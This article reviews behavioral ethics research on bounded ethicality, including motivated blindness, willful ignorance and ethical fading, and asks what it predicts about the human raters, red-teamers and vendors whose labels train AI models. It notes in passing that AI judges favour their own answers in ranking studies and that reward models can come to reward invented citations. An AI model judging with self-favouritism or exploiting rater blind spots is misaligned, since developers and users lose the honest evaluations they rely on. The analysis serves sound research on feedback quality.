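# What Bounded Ethicality Research Predicts About Human Feedback Providers

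## Bounded ethicality and how human judgments train AI models

Bounded ethicality is people's limited ability to consistently follow their own ethical standards. The term comes from behavioral ethics, a field between psychology and management research that studies how people make moral decisions in practice. Researchers in that field hold that people who mean to act well fall short in predictable ways, often without noticing.

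Bounded ethicality is relevant to artificial intelligence because companies train and test AI models partly on human judgments. One person picks the better of two chatbot answers, and the choice becomes training data. Another tries to get a model to misbehave and reports what it did. Scattered mistakes largely cancel out over many judgments, but a model can learn a mistake that all these people make. Bounded ethicality is a theory of mistakes that people share, so it yields predictions about this kind of work. Few studies have tested those predictions on the people who do it. Most of the evidence comes from other groups, such as students, auditors and negotiators, and the inference from them to AI training can fail at several points.

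### Where the idea comes from

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, argued in the 1950s that human rationality is "bounded", meaning that people's situation and the mind's limited computing power restrict how well they can choose. Starting in the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that the resulting errors are predictable because people rely on mental shortcuts that fail in characteristic ways.

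In *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest* (2005), Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji applied the idea of bounded rationality to ethics. They used "bounded ethicality" for limits on the quality of decisions with ethical significance, and treated these as the cases of bounded rationality in which the decision-maker's own self is central. Such decisions are limited by motivation as well as by mental computing power. People want to see themselves as moral, competent and deserving, and each of these beliefs makes a conflict of interest look harmless. They assume that they would resist an unfair gain, that they are qualified to judge, and that they have earned whatever advantage results. The resulting errors are unintentional but systematic, and tend to favour the person and the groups they belong to.

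The chapter is a theoretical argument that draws on other people's experiments. In one set of five studies that Chugh and colleagues cite, about 85% of participants rated themselves more objective than their average peer. In another, participants who learned about self-serving bias expected more of it from others but still exempted themselves. A study of environmental attitudes found that people overrated themselves on vague qualities, such as concern for the environment, but were more realistic about recycling, which somebody could check. Comparing two chatbot answers for tone or harmlessness seems more like judging a vague quality than reporting on recycling, but this is an inference, and none of these participants were rating AI.

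In *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019) define bounded ethicality more narrowly, as people deviating from their own values systematically and predictably without being aware of it. This is harder to demonstrate than bad behavior alone, because a researcher has to know both what the person valued and what they noticed at the time.

Their example helps distinguish bounded ethicality from dishonesty and ignorance. Bernard Madoff, who ran a vast investment fraud, reported excellent returns for years with almost no ups and downs. When researchers show people an unlabeled chart of such a fund next to three ordinary ones, most people, including sophisticated investors, recommend the fraudulent one. Madoff was dishonest because he knowingly and intentionally deceived people. A client who could not read a chart of returns would have been ignorant.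 A trader quoted by Rees and colleagues illustrates bounded ethicality. He and his colleagues knew that the steady gains were statistically impossible, wondered how Madoff managed it, and then stopped wondering. They had the information and, as far as one can tell, no wish to defraud anyone. More information would have solved the client's problem and penalties might have deterred Madoff, but it is less clear what would have helped the trader.

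Researchers have proposed several mechanisms behind bounded ethicality, and three matter most for people who judge AI outputs. Motivated blindness is the failure to notice wrongdoing or harm when noticing it would go against one's interest or role. Ethical fading occurs when a person stops seeing the moral side of a decision and treats it as a business or technical matter. Moral licensing is behaving less morally because of an earlier good deed.

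### Who provides feedback, and what they do

A feedback provider is anyone whose judgments a developer uses to train or test an AI model. The best-known kind is the rater, a person paid to compare, score or label model outputs. Many raters are crowd workers, who pick up tasks through an online platform. According to a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company engages crowd workers through such platforms to choose between outputs, evaluate safety and do adversarial testing. For the earlier Claude 4 models, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as listing data-labeling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in among its data sources.

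AI developers usually find raters through a vendor, a company that recruits the workers, passes on instructions and checks the results. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, which supply AI companies with programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists at rates that can reach $150 an hour or more. The use of experts has grown because the questions have become harder. About 1,000 software engineers have been giving feedback on Anthropic's coding tool through the vendor Snorkel AI, according to Business Insider's *Inside the unseen operation to turbocharge Claude Code*, and two of them reported earning $280 per task. In 2025 Nieman Lab described journalists on the Outlier platform who labeled data, drafted test prompts and graded answers for accuracy and grammar. Other raters do work closer to content moderation. Casilli (2025), in *The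 Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a newspaper report on people who check chatbot answers for safety and steer models away from harmful ones.

How workers experience this work matters for the psychology. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a former content marketer identified by the pseudonym Katya. Mercor hired her after an interview with an AI and had her install monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who invented questions users might ask, wrote the ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers spoke only of "the client", so Katya never learned whose model she was training or for what purpose. The project disappeared within days. On her next project, she scored real users' conversations with a chatbot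 on how well it had followed instructions and whether its tone was right.

Users give feedback too, mostly without pay and often without much thought. Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* shows ChatGPT presenting a user with two answers side by side, and a research demo that collects a single thumbs up or down. Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub that training data may include user feedback and bug reports. A user who clicks on the more pleasant answer has no sponsor (the party that a rater or tester works for or answers to), so any bias in that choice must come from somewhere else.

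Finally, red-teamers try to make a model misbehave so they can find its faults before others do. Some are crowd workers. Others belong to outside organizations, including government bodies, that test whether Anthropic's models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, lead to a loss of human control, or manipulate people in harmful ways. Raters usually choose between two texts, while red-teamers usually report what they find, and they can miss a fault because they never looked in the right place.

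AI systems now do part of this work. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model ranks the outputs in place of a person. Constitutional AI is a version of this method in which the model applies written principles. Developers also have AI judges check answers against rubrics, which list what a good answer to a particular question must contain. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference judgments as the two dominant forms of supervision in fields where answers can't be verified automatically. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, still call learning from human preferences the dominant approach. They present rubrics as a response to its weaknesses, mainly that a single score hides the reasons behind it.

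People have only a peripheral role in the most automated versions. *Rubricon* (2026) had one AI write rubrics for 1,204 health questions and a second apply them during the training of a third. It then tested the trained model on 500 further questions against rubrics written by human experts, so human judgment was still the standard for evaluation. It is hard to say how much of the total labor has moved to machines, since Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of the modern training process. Human lapses still matter after this shift, and it may concentrate them. When one expert writes the rubric for a question, an omission affects every answer that the AI judge scores against it, and there may be no second expert whose different omission would balance it.

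### From a label to a reward

A preference label is a record that a rater judged one of two outputs better than the other. Raters may express the judgment on a graded scale (early Claude models used eight points with no tie), but in practice, Lambert notes, almost every developer reduces it to "chosen" and "rejected". To turn a pile of such labels into something a machine can optimize, developers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden quality, u, and that the chance of a rater preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference:

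P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(u_A − u_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the two outputs are equally good, the difference is zero and the formula gives 50%. As A becomes better than the other output, the probability rises towards 100%, steeply at first and then more slowly.

Nobody observes u directly, so developers train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) describes the standard procedure. The developer puts the reward model's scores into the formula in place of u, compares the predicted preferences with the recorded labels, and adjusts the network to minimize the gap. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce outputs that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).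 A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and fits the chatbot to the labels themselves, so mistakes in the labels affect the chatbot even more directly.

The formula has no term for the rater, so whatever led people to choose A over B, whether accuracy, flattery, fatigue or the layout of the screen, ends up in the same number. Lambert adds that the underlying theory assumes stable and consistent preferences, while real ones drift during labeling, change with the framing of the question and are sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

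An example shows why the direction of errors matters. Suppose A is truly better than B by 0.4. By the formula, sigmoid(0.4), or about 60%, of careful labels favor A. Now let 20% of the labels flip at random because raters misclick or lose concentration. A keeps four fifths of its 60% (48%) and gains one fifth of B's 40% (8%), for a total of 56%. A reward model fitted to those labels would estimate the gap at about 0.24 instead of 0.4, but it would still rank A first.

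Suppose instead that no label flips and every rater shares a bias of 0.8 towards B, perhaps because B is more agreeable. The formula becomes sigmoid(0.4 − 0.8), which is about 40%, so most labels now favor B, the worse answer. The table gives the chance that a majority of labels favors A as a developer collects more labels.

| Labels collected | Careful labels (60% favor A) | 20% flipped at random (56% favor A) | Shared bias of 0.8 towards B (40% favor A) |
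|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 75% | 66% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 89% | 2% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

With random error, a bigger budget buys the right order. With shared error it buys near-certainty about the wrong one. (Developers rarely collect a thousand labels on a single pair, but a reward model pools what it learns from many similar pairs, which has much the same effect.)

In this example, the labels split evenly if half the raters are biased, and any larger share of biased raters reverses the order. A bias that raises both answers equally has no effect, because only the difference between them enters the formula. A rater who thinks too well of everything a sponsor's model produces therefore doesn't distort comparisons between two of its outputs, but the same bias seriously distorts judgments of whether a single output is harmful and comparisons with a competitor's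 output.

Developers can't detect the problem from the rate of agreement among raters alone, either. In the example, two careful raters agree with each other 52% of the time, and so do two raters who share the bias.

### What makes a label wrong

All this assumes that A is better, but in rating work it is often unclear how to decide that. Buyl and colleagues imagine a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate. One answer lists possible illnesses, another sends the user to a doctor, and another offers reassurance. Raters will choose differently depending on whether they put accuracy, expert advice or calming the user first, and none of them will have made a mistake.

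Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that whether a label is wrong depends on the rater's role. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. A label is then wrong if the designers would have chosen differently, and the designers may overrule it freely. OpenAI worked this way on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected raters partly for agreement with their own labels, with 75% as a soft cutoff.

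Raters may also supply evidence of a fact. The fact can be an ordinary one, such as whether a statement is true, in which case an inaccurate label is an error. It can also be a fact about what a community thinks. A lone dissenting label may then be good evidence, and the error to worry about is an unrepresentative pool of raters. Coyne classifies Anthropic's early work as evidence because the researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement.

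Raters may instead hold some authority of their own, like a small legislature whose choices count because of whom its members represent. In that case, there is no external standard for checking their collective judgment, and a designer who discards labels for being unexpected is overriding their vote.

Developers seldom tell raters which of these roles they have. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and a rater could reasonably have read that as company policy, community standards or a request for a personal opinion. Coyne suggests such vagueness may partly explain why raters agree with each other so little.

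Bounded ethicality adds another standard, the rater's own, which does not always agree with Coyne's roles. Suppose a rater firmly believes that a chatbot should warn people about dangerous drug interactions. Late in a shift, with instructions that stress brevity, she prefers the short answer without the warning. She has lapsed by her own standard. If her job was to extend the designers' judgment and they wanted brevity, the label is correct. If her job was to say which answer is safer, it is wrong. If she was exercising authority, her vote still counts, but she would have voted differently on reflection, which weakens the case that it represents anyone. A lapse in the psychologists' sense is therefore not always an error in the data, and a sincere, attentive rater can still be mistaken.

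The choice of role also determines which safeguards can work. Many developers test raters against "gold" labels that the test's designers wrote. This catches an error common among raters only if the designers do not make it too. If the designers have the same commercial interest in overlooking a fault as the raters they pay, the gold labels will contain the same error, and the test will screen out the raters who avoided it.

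### Four premises behind any prediction

To get from a finding in behavioral ethics to a flaw in an AI model, four things have to be true together.

1. The effect is real. Researchers must have found it in samples large enough to trust, and others must have found it again. Nothing about AI can rescue a prediction whose psychological basis was a fluke.

2. The conditions that produce the effect hold in rating work. Motivated blindness requires an interest that noticing would harm, and Katya, who did not know whose model she was training, had no obvious stake in that model's reputation. She did have a stake in keeping the job. Ethical fading requires some other concern to crowd out the moral one, which a timer or a checklist might do. Moral licensing requires an earlier act that the rater regards as a good deed, and it is an open question whether flagging a harmful answer feels like one or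 just feels like work.

3. The errors share a direction. A common employer, common instructions and a common pay scheme all push that way. But raters' interests do not simply coincide with those of their sponsors. In a survey of US data workers by the union CWA, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, 36% believed they were training it to replace their own, and 74% worried about its contribution to disinformation. Some of them might judge the sponsor's model more harshly than it deserves. Mixed motives of that kind would partly cancel, and a real psychological effect could then leave little trace in the pooled labels.

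4. The reward model learns the errors. For that, the bias has to go with something in the text that the model can detect, such as a flattering tone or a missing warning. A lapse that favors A on one occasion and B on the next, with no connection to what they contain, amounts to noise. Buyl and colleagues found that reward models trained on human preferences can closely reproduce the way raters rank competing principles, which suggests that they can pick up quite subtle habits. The same researchers found that further training did not reliably pass those habits on to the chatbot itself. Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose measure this last step more directly.

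The prediction holds only if all four premises do. If each had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the prediction would have a chance of about 24%. These figures are illustrative, and the real ones surely differ between mechanisms. Motivated blindness, for instance, gives raters an obvious reason to err in the same direction, because the same sponsor pays them all, while moral licensing depends on what each rater did earlier in the day.

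## Motivated blindness: overlooking what one has an interest in not seeing

*Ethical Breakdowns* (Bazerman and Tenbrunsel, 2011) illustrates motivated blindness with the credit-rating agencies that gave top grades to poor mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies collected fees from the companies they rated, and an agency with lax standards had the best chance of winning new clients. In another example, a manager who has just hired someone is less likely than other people to notice the new employee's ethical infractions, particularly ones that improve the employee's results, and may quickly explain away any hint of a problem.

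People who judge AI outputs seem to be in a similar position, since many depend for their income on companies with a stake in the result.

### Bribery, motivated reasoning and willful ignorance

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that most biased auditors believe their own reports. They consider conscious corruption, such as a bribed auditor signing accounts he knows are false, the exception. In their view, penalties do little to deter auditors who believe what they report. Investigators also won't find an incriminating memo in these cases, because the auditors had no corrupt intention to write down.

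Motivated reasoning is the habit of reaching the conclusions one wants to reach, on any subject. When it keeps people from noticing wrongdoing or harm, it is called motivated blindness.

A person can also decide not to find out, which researchers call willful ignorance. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) studied this with a game in which one player chooses between $6 and $5 for themselves. The choice also gives another player either $1 or $5, but the first player can't see which option gives which amount without clicking a button, which is free. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% of the original players chose without clicking.

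Later studies support the result. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments with 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided information they could easily have had. When participants could avoid the information, altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the experimenters provided it. The rate of avoidance ranged from 16% to 73% in the 14 studies that Grossman and Hua compared. It rises under time pressure and when the information is hidden by default. Some participants leave the information hidden because they aren't paying attention, so not all of this ignorance is motivated.

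In rating work, willful ignorance and motivated blindness differ in whether the information has reached the rater. A rater who doesn't look up whether a cited study exists may be willfully ignorant, while one who reads a dangerous dosage and overlooks it because marking it would cause trouble shows motivated blindness. Many more experiments have studied willful ignorance. It is more common when checking is optional and time is limited, as when raters compare two answers on a screen under time pressure and are left to check them themselves. The participants in these experiments weren't rating AI, but it is safer to infer that raters will skip optional checks than that they will overlook a fault they have read.

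### What happens to judgment when someone takes a side

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. In one case, a sporting goods chain had sold one-year, three-year and lifetime memberships, and counted all the fees as income in the year it received them. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor, who would presumably want the truth. The auditors judged whether the company's accounts were acceptable and gave their own figure for what it should have reported.

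Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for an investor (p = .037; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4 times in 100). Over five cases, that is two extra approvals for every five auditors. The auditors' own valuations also leaned towards the company that had hired them, but this difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = .081). The printed test statistic implies a p of about .046, so either the statistic or the printed p is a misprint. The reported averages fit p = .081 better.

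This evidence is modest, since only one of two measures showed a clear result. But the setup made an effect hard to find. The auditors' only tie to the company was a line in a hypothetical case, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". All of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and several worried about how that reflected on them. Years of experience made no difference to the results.

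The second experiment used 112 paid volunteers and real money. Each played the buyer or seller of a company, or an agent advising one of the two, and all read the same information. After advising their side, the agents told the experimenter privately what they thought the company was worth. They were told to be as impartial as possible, and earned an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of a valuation by eight professors of accounting and finance. The professors' valuation was $14 million, but sellers' agents still gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million.

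A third experiment repeated the procedure with another 112 people and varied how well the agents knew their clients. In both, the agents realized that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much.

| Agents | Average private valuation | Distance from the experts' $14m | Agents' own estimate of their bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers', Experiment 2 | $9.8m | −$4.2m | −$0.1m |
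| Sellers', Experiment 2 | $17.6m | +$3.6m | +$0.9m |
| Buyers', Experiment 3 | $11.3m | −$2.7m | −$0.6m |
| Sellers', Experiment 3 | $16.5m | +$2.5m | +$1.1m |

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman write that the sellers' agents in Experiment 2 were $2.9 million above the experts, which doesn't match their own average of $17.6 million. Comparing the two sides with each other avoids this problem and doesn't require assuming that the experts were right. In Experiment 2 the sides were $7.8 million apart, and the agents' estimates of their own bias account for about $1 million of that. In Experiment 3 the gap was $5.2 million, of which the agents recognized less than $2 million. They were also overconfident, since 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts and only 25% were.

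In Experiment 2, some agents received a flat $9, others earned more if their side got a better price, and others hoped for up to $10 in further business from their client. These schemes made no significant difference to the agents' private valuations. Even agents on the flat fee leaned towards their side, although they could only lose by it. In Experiment 3, personal closeness had no significant effect. Agents who never met their clients leaned less than the others ($1.4 million against $3.5 million), but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = .11). Each experiment had only 56 agents, in six groups of about nine, so only a large effect would have shown up. The experiments therefore don't rule out that pay and closeness matter, but they do make it hard to believe that bias requires a commission.

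These agents are a limited guide to raters for two reasons. They had publicly advised one side before giving a private opinion and may have wanted to stay consistent, whereas raters seldom argue for anybody. Pricing a company also involves no victim to overlook, so the result is an example of motivated reasoning, and we are inferring that it extends to overlooked harm.

An experiment with forensic experts comes closer on both counts. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same four sex offender files on two standard measures of risk. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. Those on the prosecution's side tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, the average prosecution-side score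 exceeds about 80% of defense-side scores.

The experts' task resembles scoring a chatbot's answer against a rubric, and they had an ethical duty to be impartial. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the bias was much larger on the more subjective of the two measures. If raters behave the same way, scores for tone or harmlessness should shift more with the sponsor's interest than scores for arithmetic. However, not every expert was biased, and the experts had met an attorney from the side they supposedly worked for, which few raters do.

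Competitive debaters show a similar effect outside the laboratory. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international tournaments that assign sides at random, and found that debaters came to believe factual claims that suited their side. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy did not remove it.

### How the bias builds up

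These experiments measure only a few judgments at a time. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues propose that professionals under steady pressure drift further over the years, a process they call moral seduction. They imagine an auditor who lets a client keep an accounting practice that barely stays within the rules. A year later the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor ignores it because objecting would mean questioning last year's decision. In the third year the auditor endorses a clear violation to avoid admitting the earlier errors, and hopes the client will fix it. By the fourth year, the two are actively covering up what they have done.

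The auditor's blindness has then become fraud, without any single moment at which the auditor chose to be corrupt. Several things bias auditors in the client's favor. Disappointing the client hurts the auditor immediately, while exposure is distant and uncertain. Auditors also have to justify their work to people whose wishes they know well. And people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, so an auditor who only has to accept or reject the client's accounts is more susceptible to bias than one who has to draw them up.

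The four-year sequence is a hypothesis about cases such as Enron's auditors, and nobody has observed it step by step. The evidence for it is indirect. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cite several studies in which audit quality was lower the longer auditors had worked with a client.

Some of this carries over to AI work. Raters almost always approve or reject text they did not write. A rater who has passed one overconfident medical answer has a reason to pass the next one, since marking it down would be inconsistent. But escalation takes time, and many raters don't stay long enough. Katya's first project, for example, disappeared within days. The account better fits people with lasting ties, such as a vendor's quality managers, a lab's in-house evaluators, or outside red-teamers who hope for another contract.

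### Whose approval a rater needs

The AI lab ultimately pays for the labels, but other people decide whether a particular rater keeps earning. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), a research project on training models to be both helpful and harmless, the data vendor's quality team reviewed finished batches of labels before the researchers did. At least two researchers had to agree to reject a batch. They did not require the labels to match their own judgments completely, partly because that might have introduced their own biases.

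*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) examined two companies that label images for AI systems. When asked what quality meant, staff said in various ways that it meant doing what the client expects. These annotators were not comparing chatbot answers, but the finding suggests that a rater's most immediate interest is in passing review, and only indirectly in making the lab's model look good.

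An auditor's client nearly always wants a clean report, but what a lab wants from raters depends on how it will use their ratings. A lab that collects labels to make its model safer wants raters to find faults, and if reviewers reject batches that miss them, the rater gains by noticing. The same lab may prefer favourable ratings when they will appear in a published comparison or help decide whether a model is ready for release. Motivated blindness therefore predicts that raters will be more lenient towards the lab's model in those evaluations than in routine training data.

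How well raters know what the reviewer wants also matters. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues draw on research showing that people shift towards the opinions of an audience whose views they know, and are more self-critical when they respect an audience's expertise but can't easily guess its views. New raters may often be in the second situation. They then learn what reviewers prefer from each rejected batch, so any slant should grow with experience on a project. Developers could check their records for this.

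The vendor has its own interests. It depends on the lab for its contract, much as an accounting firm depends on a client. Its quality managers chose the raters and vouched for them, so they resemble the manager who has just made a hire.

### What a rater gains by missing a fault

Missing a fault can save a rater time. Marking an answer as harmful or false may require a written justification, and confirming the fault may require looking things up. A rater with a target for tasks per hour therefore has a reason to find the answer acceptable.

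Economists explain such lapses more simply. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models the rater as choosing how careful to be, given the effort required and the terms of the contract. The company can't observe care directly, so it has to design the contract to encourage it. If this account is complete, better incentives should fix the problem. But motivated blindness implies that part of the error is not a choice, and that raters who try hard will still give biased ratings. The agents who gave slanted valuations despite a $3 reward for accuracy are evidence for this, although the reward was small.

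Agreement scores give raters another reason to miss things. Coyne lists agreement among raters as one way to validate labels, and asks whether developers should remove people who give too many unexpected responses. Suppose 30% of raters notice a subtle fault. A rater who marks it will agree with a randomly chosen colleague 30% of the time, while one who lets it pass will agree 70% of the time, so a rater who wants to stay on the project is better off not seeing it. If 70% of raters notice the fault, a rater is better off seeing it too. Scoring raters by agreement therefore rewards them for judging as the majority does, and penalizes the minority who avoid a shared error.

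*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that large-scale annotation often runs through a small number of vendors and platforms, so such lapses are more likely to share a direction. Its framework mainly concerns raters who carry the effects of safety labeling into preference ranking, but the argument about shared conditions applies equally to shared interests. Public reports typically omit how vendors route tasks and what raters worked on before, so outsiders can't easily examine these conditions.

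A reward model could learn such errors fairly easily. Raters have most reason to miss the faults that take longest to confirm, such as an invented citation in a fluent paragraph. If they regularly miss these but penalize obvious faults, training would reduce only the obvious ones. It could even reward an invented citation that makes an answer look better supported. Plain inattention would have much the same effect, so this pattern in the labels would not prove that motivated blindness caused it.

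### Hiding which model is the sponsor's

Raters can favor the sponsor's model only if they can identify its answers. A rater who sees two unlabeled answers, one from the sponsor's model and one from a competitor's, may want to please the sponsor but doesn't know which choice would do so. Any leniency then applies equally to both answers and doesn't affect the comparison.

Even when model names are hidden, raters can sometimes guess from the style which response came from the sponsor's model. Someone who guesses correctly 70% of the time would lean towards the sponsor in 70% of pairs and towards the competitor in 30%, which leaves roughly 40% of the original bias. Hiding the name reduces bias less when raters judge a single model, since they can reasonably assume it belongs to the sponsor. It also doesn't change raters' interest in working quickly or agreeing with colleagues.

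Experiments on financial advice support the idea of motivated blindness. In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) paid advisors a commission for recommending one of two investments. Advisors who knew which investment earned the commission before they evaluated the two gave more biased advice than those who found out afterwards. *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) confirmed that the order matters, using experiments with more than 9,000 participants and a commission of only 15 cents.

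They also let advisors choose the order. When the choice had a price, 30% paid to see the evidence about quality first, and 41% paid to see their commission first. Advisors who paid to see their commission first were more likely to recommend the product that paid the commission if they got that order. These advisors seem to have sought conditions that would help them fool themselves, which makes motivated blindness harder to distinguish from willful ignorance.

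### Tests on people who judge AI outputs

No published experiment appears to have tested whether human raters favor a model's outputs because its developer pays them. The nearest evidence about annotators concerns their attitudes toward AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels that an AI had suggested. Those with a favorable view of AI left more of its errors in place. Those with a negative view sometimes changed labels that were already right, but were more accurate overall. More than half the annotators skipped the attitude survey, and the researchers did not assign attitudes at random, so something else may explain the difference. Still, the study observed people doing this kind of work on a task with objectively correct answers, and it suggests that what they want to believe about AI affects which errors they catch.

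*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines companies that sell training data to AI developers and also publish rankings of those developers' models, a conflict of interest much like that of the credit-rating agencies. The researchers simulated two such companies, each using the same annotators for both jobs, and assumed that everyone acted in good faith. A model trained on certain people's answers may suit those people's taste when they judge it. This would favor the company's customers even if no one had a motive to overlook faults in their models, so an advantage for customers in real rankings would not be enough to demonstrate motivated blindness.

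AI judges showed favoritism in two experiments that gave them nothing to gain from it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI models ranked answers to 200 medical questions and tended to favor their own, even when the names were hidden. Revealing the names reduced the bias by about 0.09 of a position in the ranking. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that names had the opposite effect on three earlier models, whose ratings for informativeness rose by 8 to 10 percentage points when an answer was falsely labeled with the judge's own name. Hiding names can't remove a preference that comes from the text itself.

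A direct test on human raters would be fairly cheap. A developer could show the same pairs of answers to two groups, telling one group that the maker of answer A was paying for the work and the other that the maker of answer B was. If the labels were independent, about 1,600 labels from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point shift. Labels from the same person are not fully independent, so a real test would need somewhat more.

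## Ethical fading: when a moral choice is treated as a technical one

Ethical fading occurs when people lose sight of the moral side of a decision. A rater may be thinking about whether an answer is concise and on topic, and never ask whether it could hurt someone. She can then approve a dangerous answer even if she has nothing to gain from the model's success. Motivated blindness, by contrast, requires that she have an interest in not noticing the danger.

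*Ethical Fading* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 2004) attributes the process to self-deception. Rees and colleagues add that something relevant to the task, such as a goal or a deadline, usually hides the moral issue. The person may have seen the issue clearly beforehand, and an onlooker may still see it. While the issue is hidden, people's values have no influence on the decision, however sincerely they hold them. For this reason, Tenbrunsel and Messick expect little from ethics training that ignores self-deception.

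### Four routes to fading

Euphemism is one route to ethical fading. "Collateral damage" refers to dead civilians without calling them to mind, and "severity 2 issue" could do the same for advice that might kill a diabetic. Rees and colleagues cite experiments in which players were less generous in a game called "Wall Street" than in one called a "community" game, although the payoffs were identical. This suggests that a name can change behavior, but the cause may not be ethical fading, since people who hear "Wall Street" may expect the other players to be selfish.

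People can also gradually become less sensitive to wrongdoing, as the imagined auditor did over four years, because each step is only slightly worse than the one before.

A third route to ethical fading is misjudging the causes of an outcome. Moore (2016), in *Always the hero to ourselves*, describes a study in which participants judged whether a voice they heard was their own. Their answers depended partly on how they felt about themselves at the time. Moore suggests that people disown their immoral acts in a similar way. Raters can point to many other causes, since a model wrote the text, other people also labeled it, and a company decides how to use the labels. They would be partly right, because a single label usually changes very little.

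Finally, people see a situation from their own position, where their own stakes look largest. Negotiators who could win $100 misrepresented information more often than those who could win $1. The usual explanation is greed, but Rees and colleagues suggest that the money also narrowed the negotiators' attention to themselves. The result fits either explanation. They also cite an experiment by Kern and Chugh in which negotiators trying to avoid a loss lied more than those pursuing a gain, but only under time pressure. Calculated greed explains this less well, because negotiators who planned to cheat should have done so even with more time to think. Raters who work against a timer and lose pay for rejected tasks face both time pressure and the risk of a loss, although nobody in these experiments was rating AI.

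### When a small penalty is worse than none

The best-known experiments on ethical fading examine penalties. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, studied dilemmas in which cooperating goes against the individual's interest but benefits the group. In one scenario, plant managers decide whether to run expensive equipment that reduces pollution. In two studies, people cooperated less under a weak sanctioning system than under none. The second study also found that sanctions led people to see the decision as a business one rather than an ethical one.

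A small chance of a fine can't make cheating more profitable, so people who were only calculating their profit would not have behaved this way. Tenbrunsel and Messick propose that a penalty first affects what kind of decision people think they face, which then determines how they think it through. Someone who sees a business decision compares the cost of complying with the likely fine, and a weak fine isn't worth avoiding. Someone who sees an ethical decision pays less attention to the size of the fine. A third study supported this second step. If the account is right, introducing a weak penalty reduces cooperation, and only a large enough penalty restores it.

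Chui and Grieder, in *The Effects of Investigative Sanctioning Systems on Wrongdoing, Reporting, and Helping*, found a similar pattern with real money, but their result has a simpler explanation. They had 384 students in Switzerland play a game in groups of three. One player could take 60 points from another and keep 40 of them. The victim could report this to the third player, the observer, who saw a computer message about what had happened. The message was right 80% of the time. If the observer backed the report, an investigation followed and reached the correct verdict 55%, 85% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. In groups without a sanctioning system, the observer's support was enough to punish the accused.

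| System | Players who stole | Victims who reported | Observers who backed a report the computer confirmed | Approximate chance that a thief was punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 93.5% | 70.3% | 53% |
| Weak (55% accurate) | 68.8% | 77.1% | 55.1% | 19% |
| Strong (85%) | 50.9% | 79.1% | 61.5% | 33% |
| Very strong (100%) | 36.8% | 88.6% | 75.0% | 53% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures and is a minimum, because it leaves out cases where observers backed a report that the computer contradicted. Stealing gained a player up to 40 points, while punishment left them 60 points worse off than if they had been honest, so stealing raised a player's expected score when the chance of punishment was below about 40%. It therefore raised the expected score under the weak system, but probably not with no system. Players who cared only about points, and who learned the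 odds over ten rounds, would have stolen more under the weak system without any change in how they saw the decision. The 1999 experiments are better evidence for fading because this explanation doesn't fit them.

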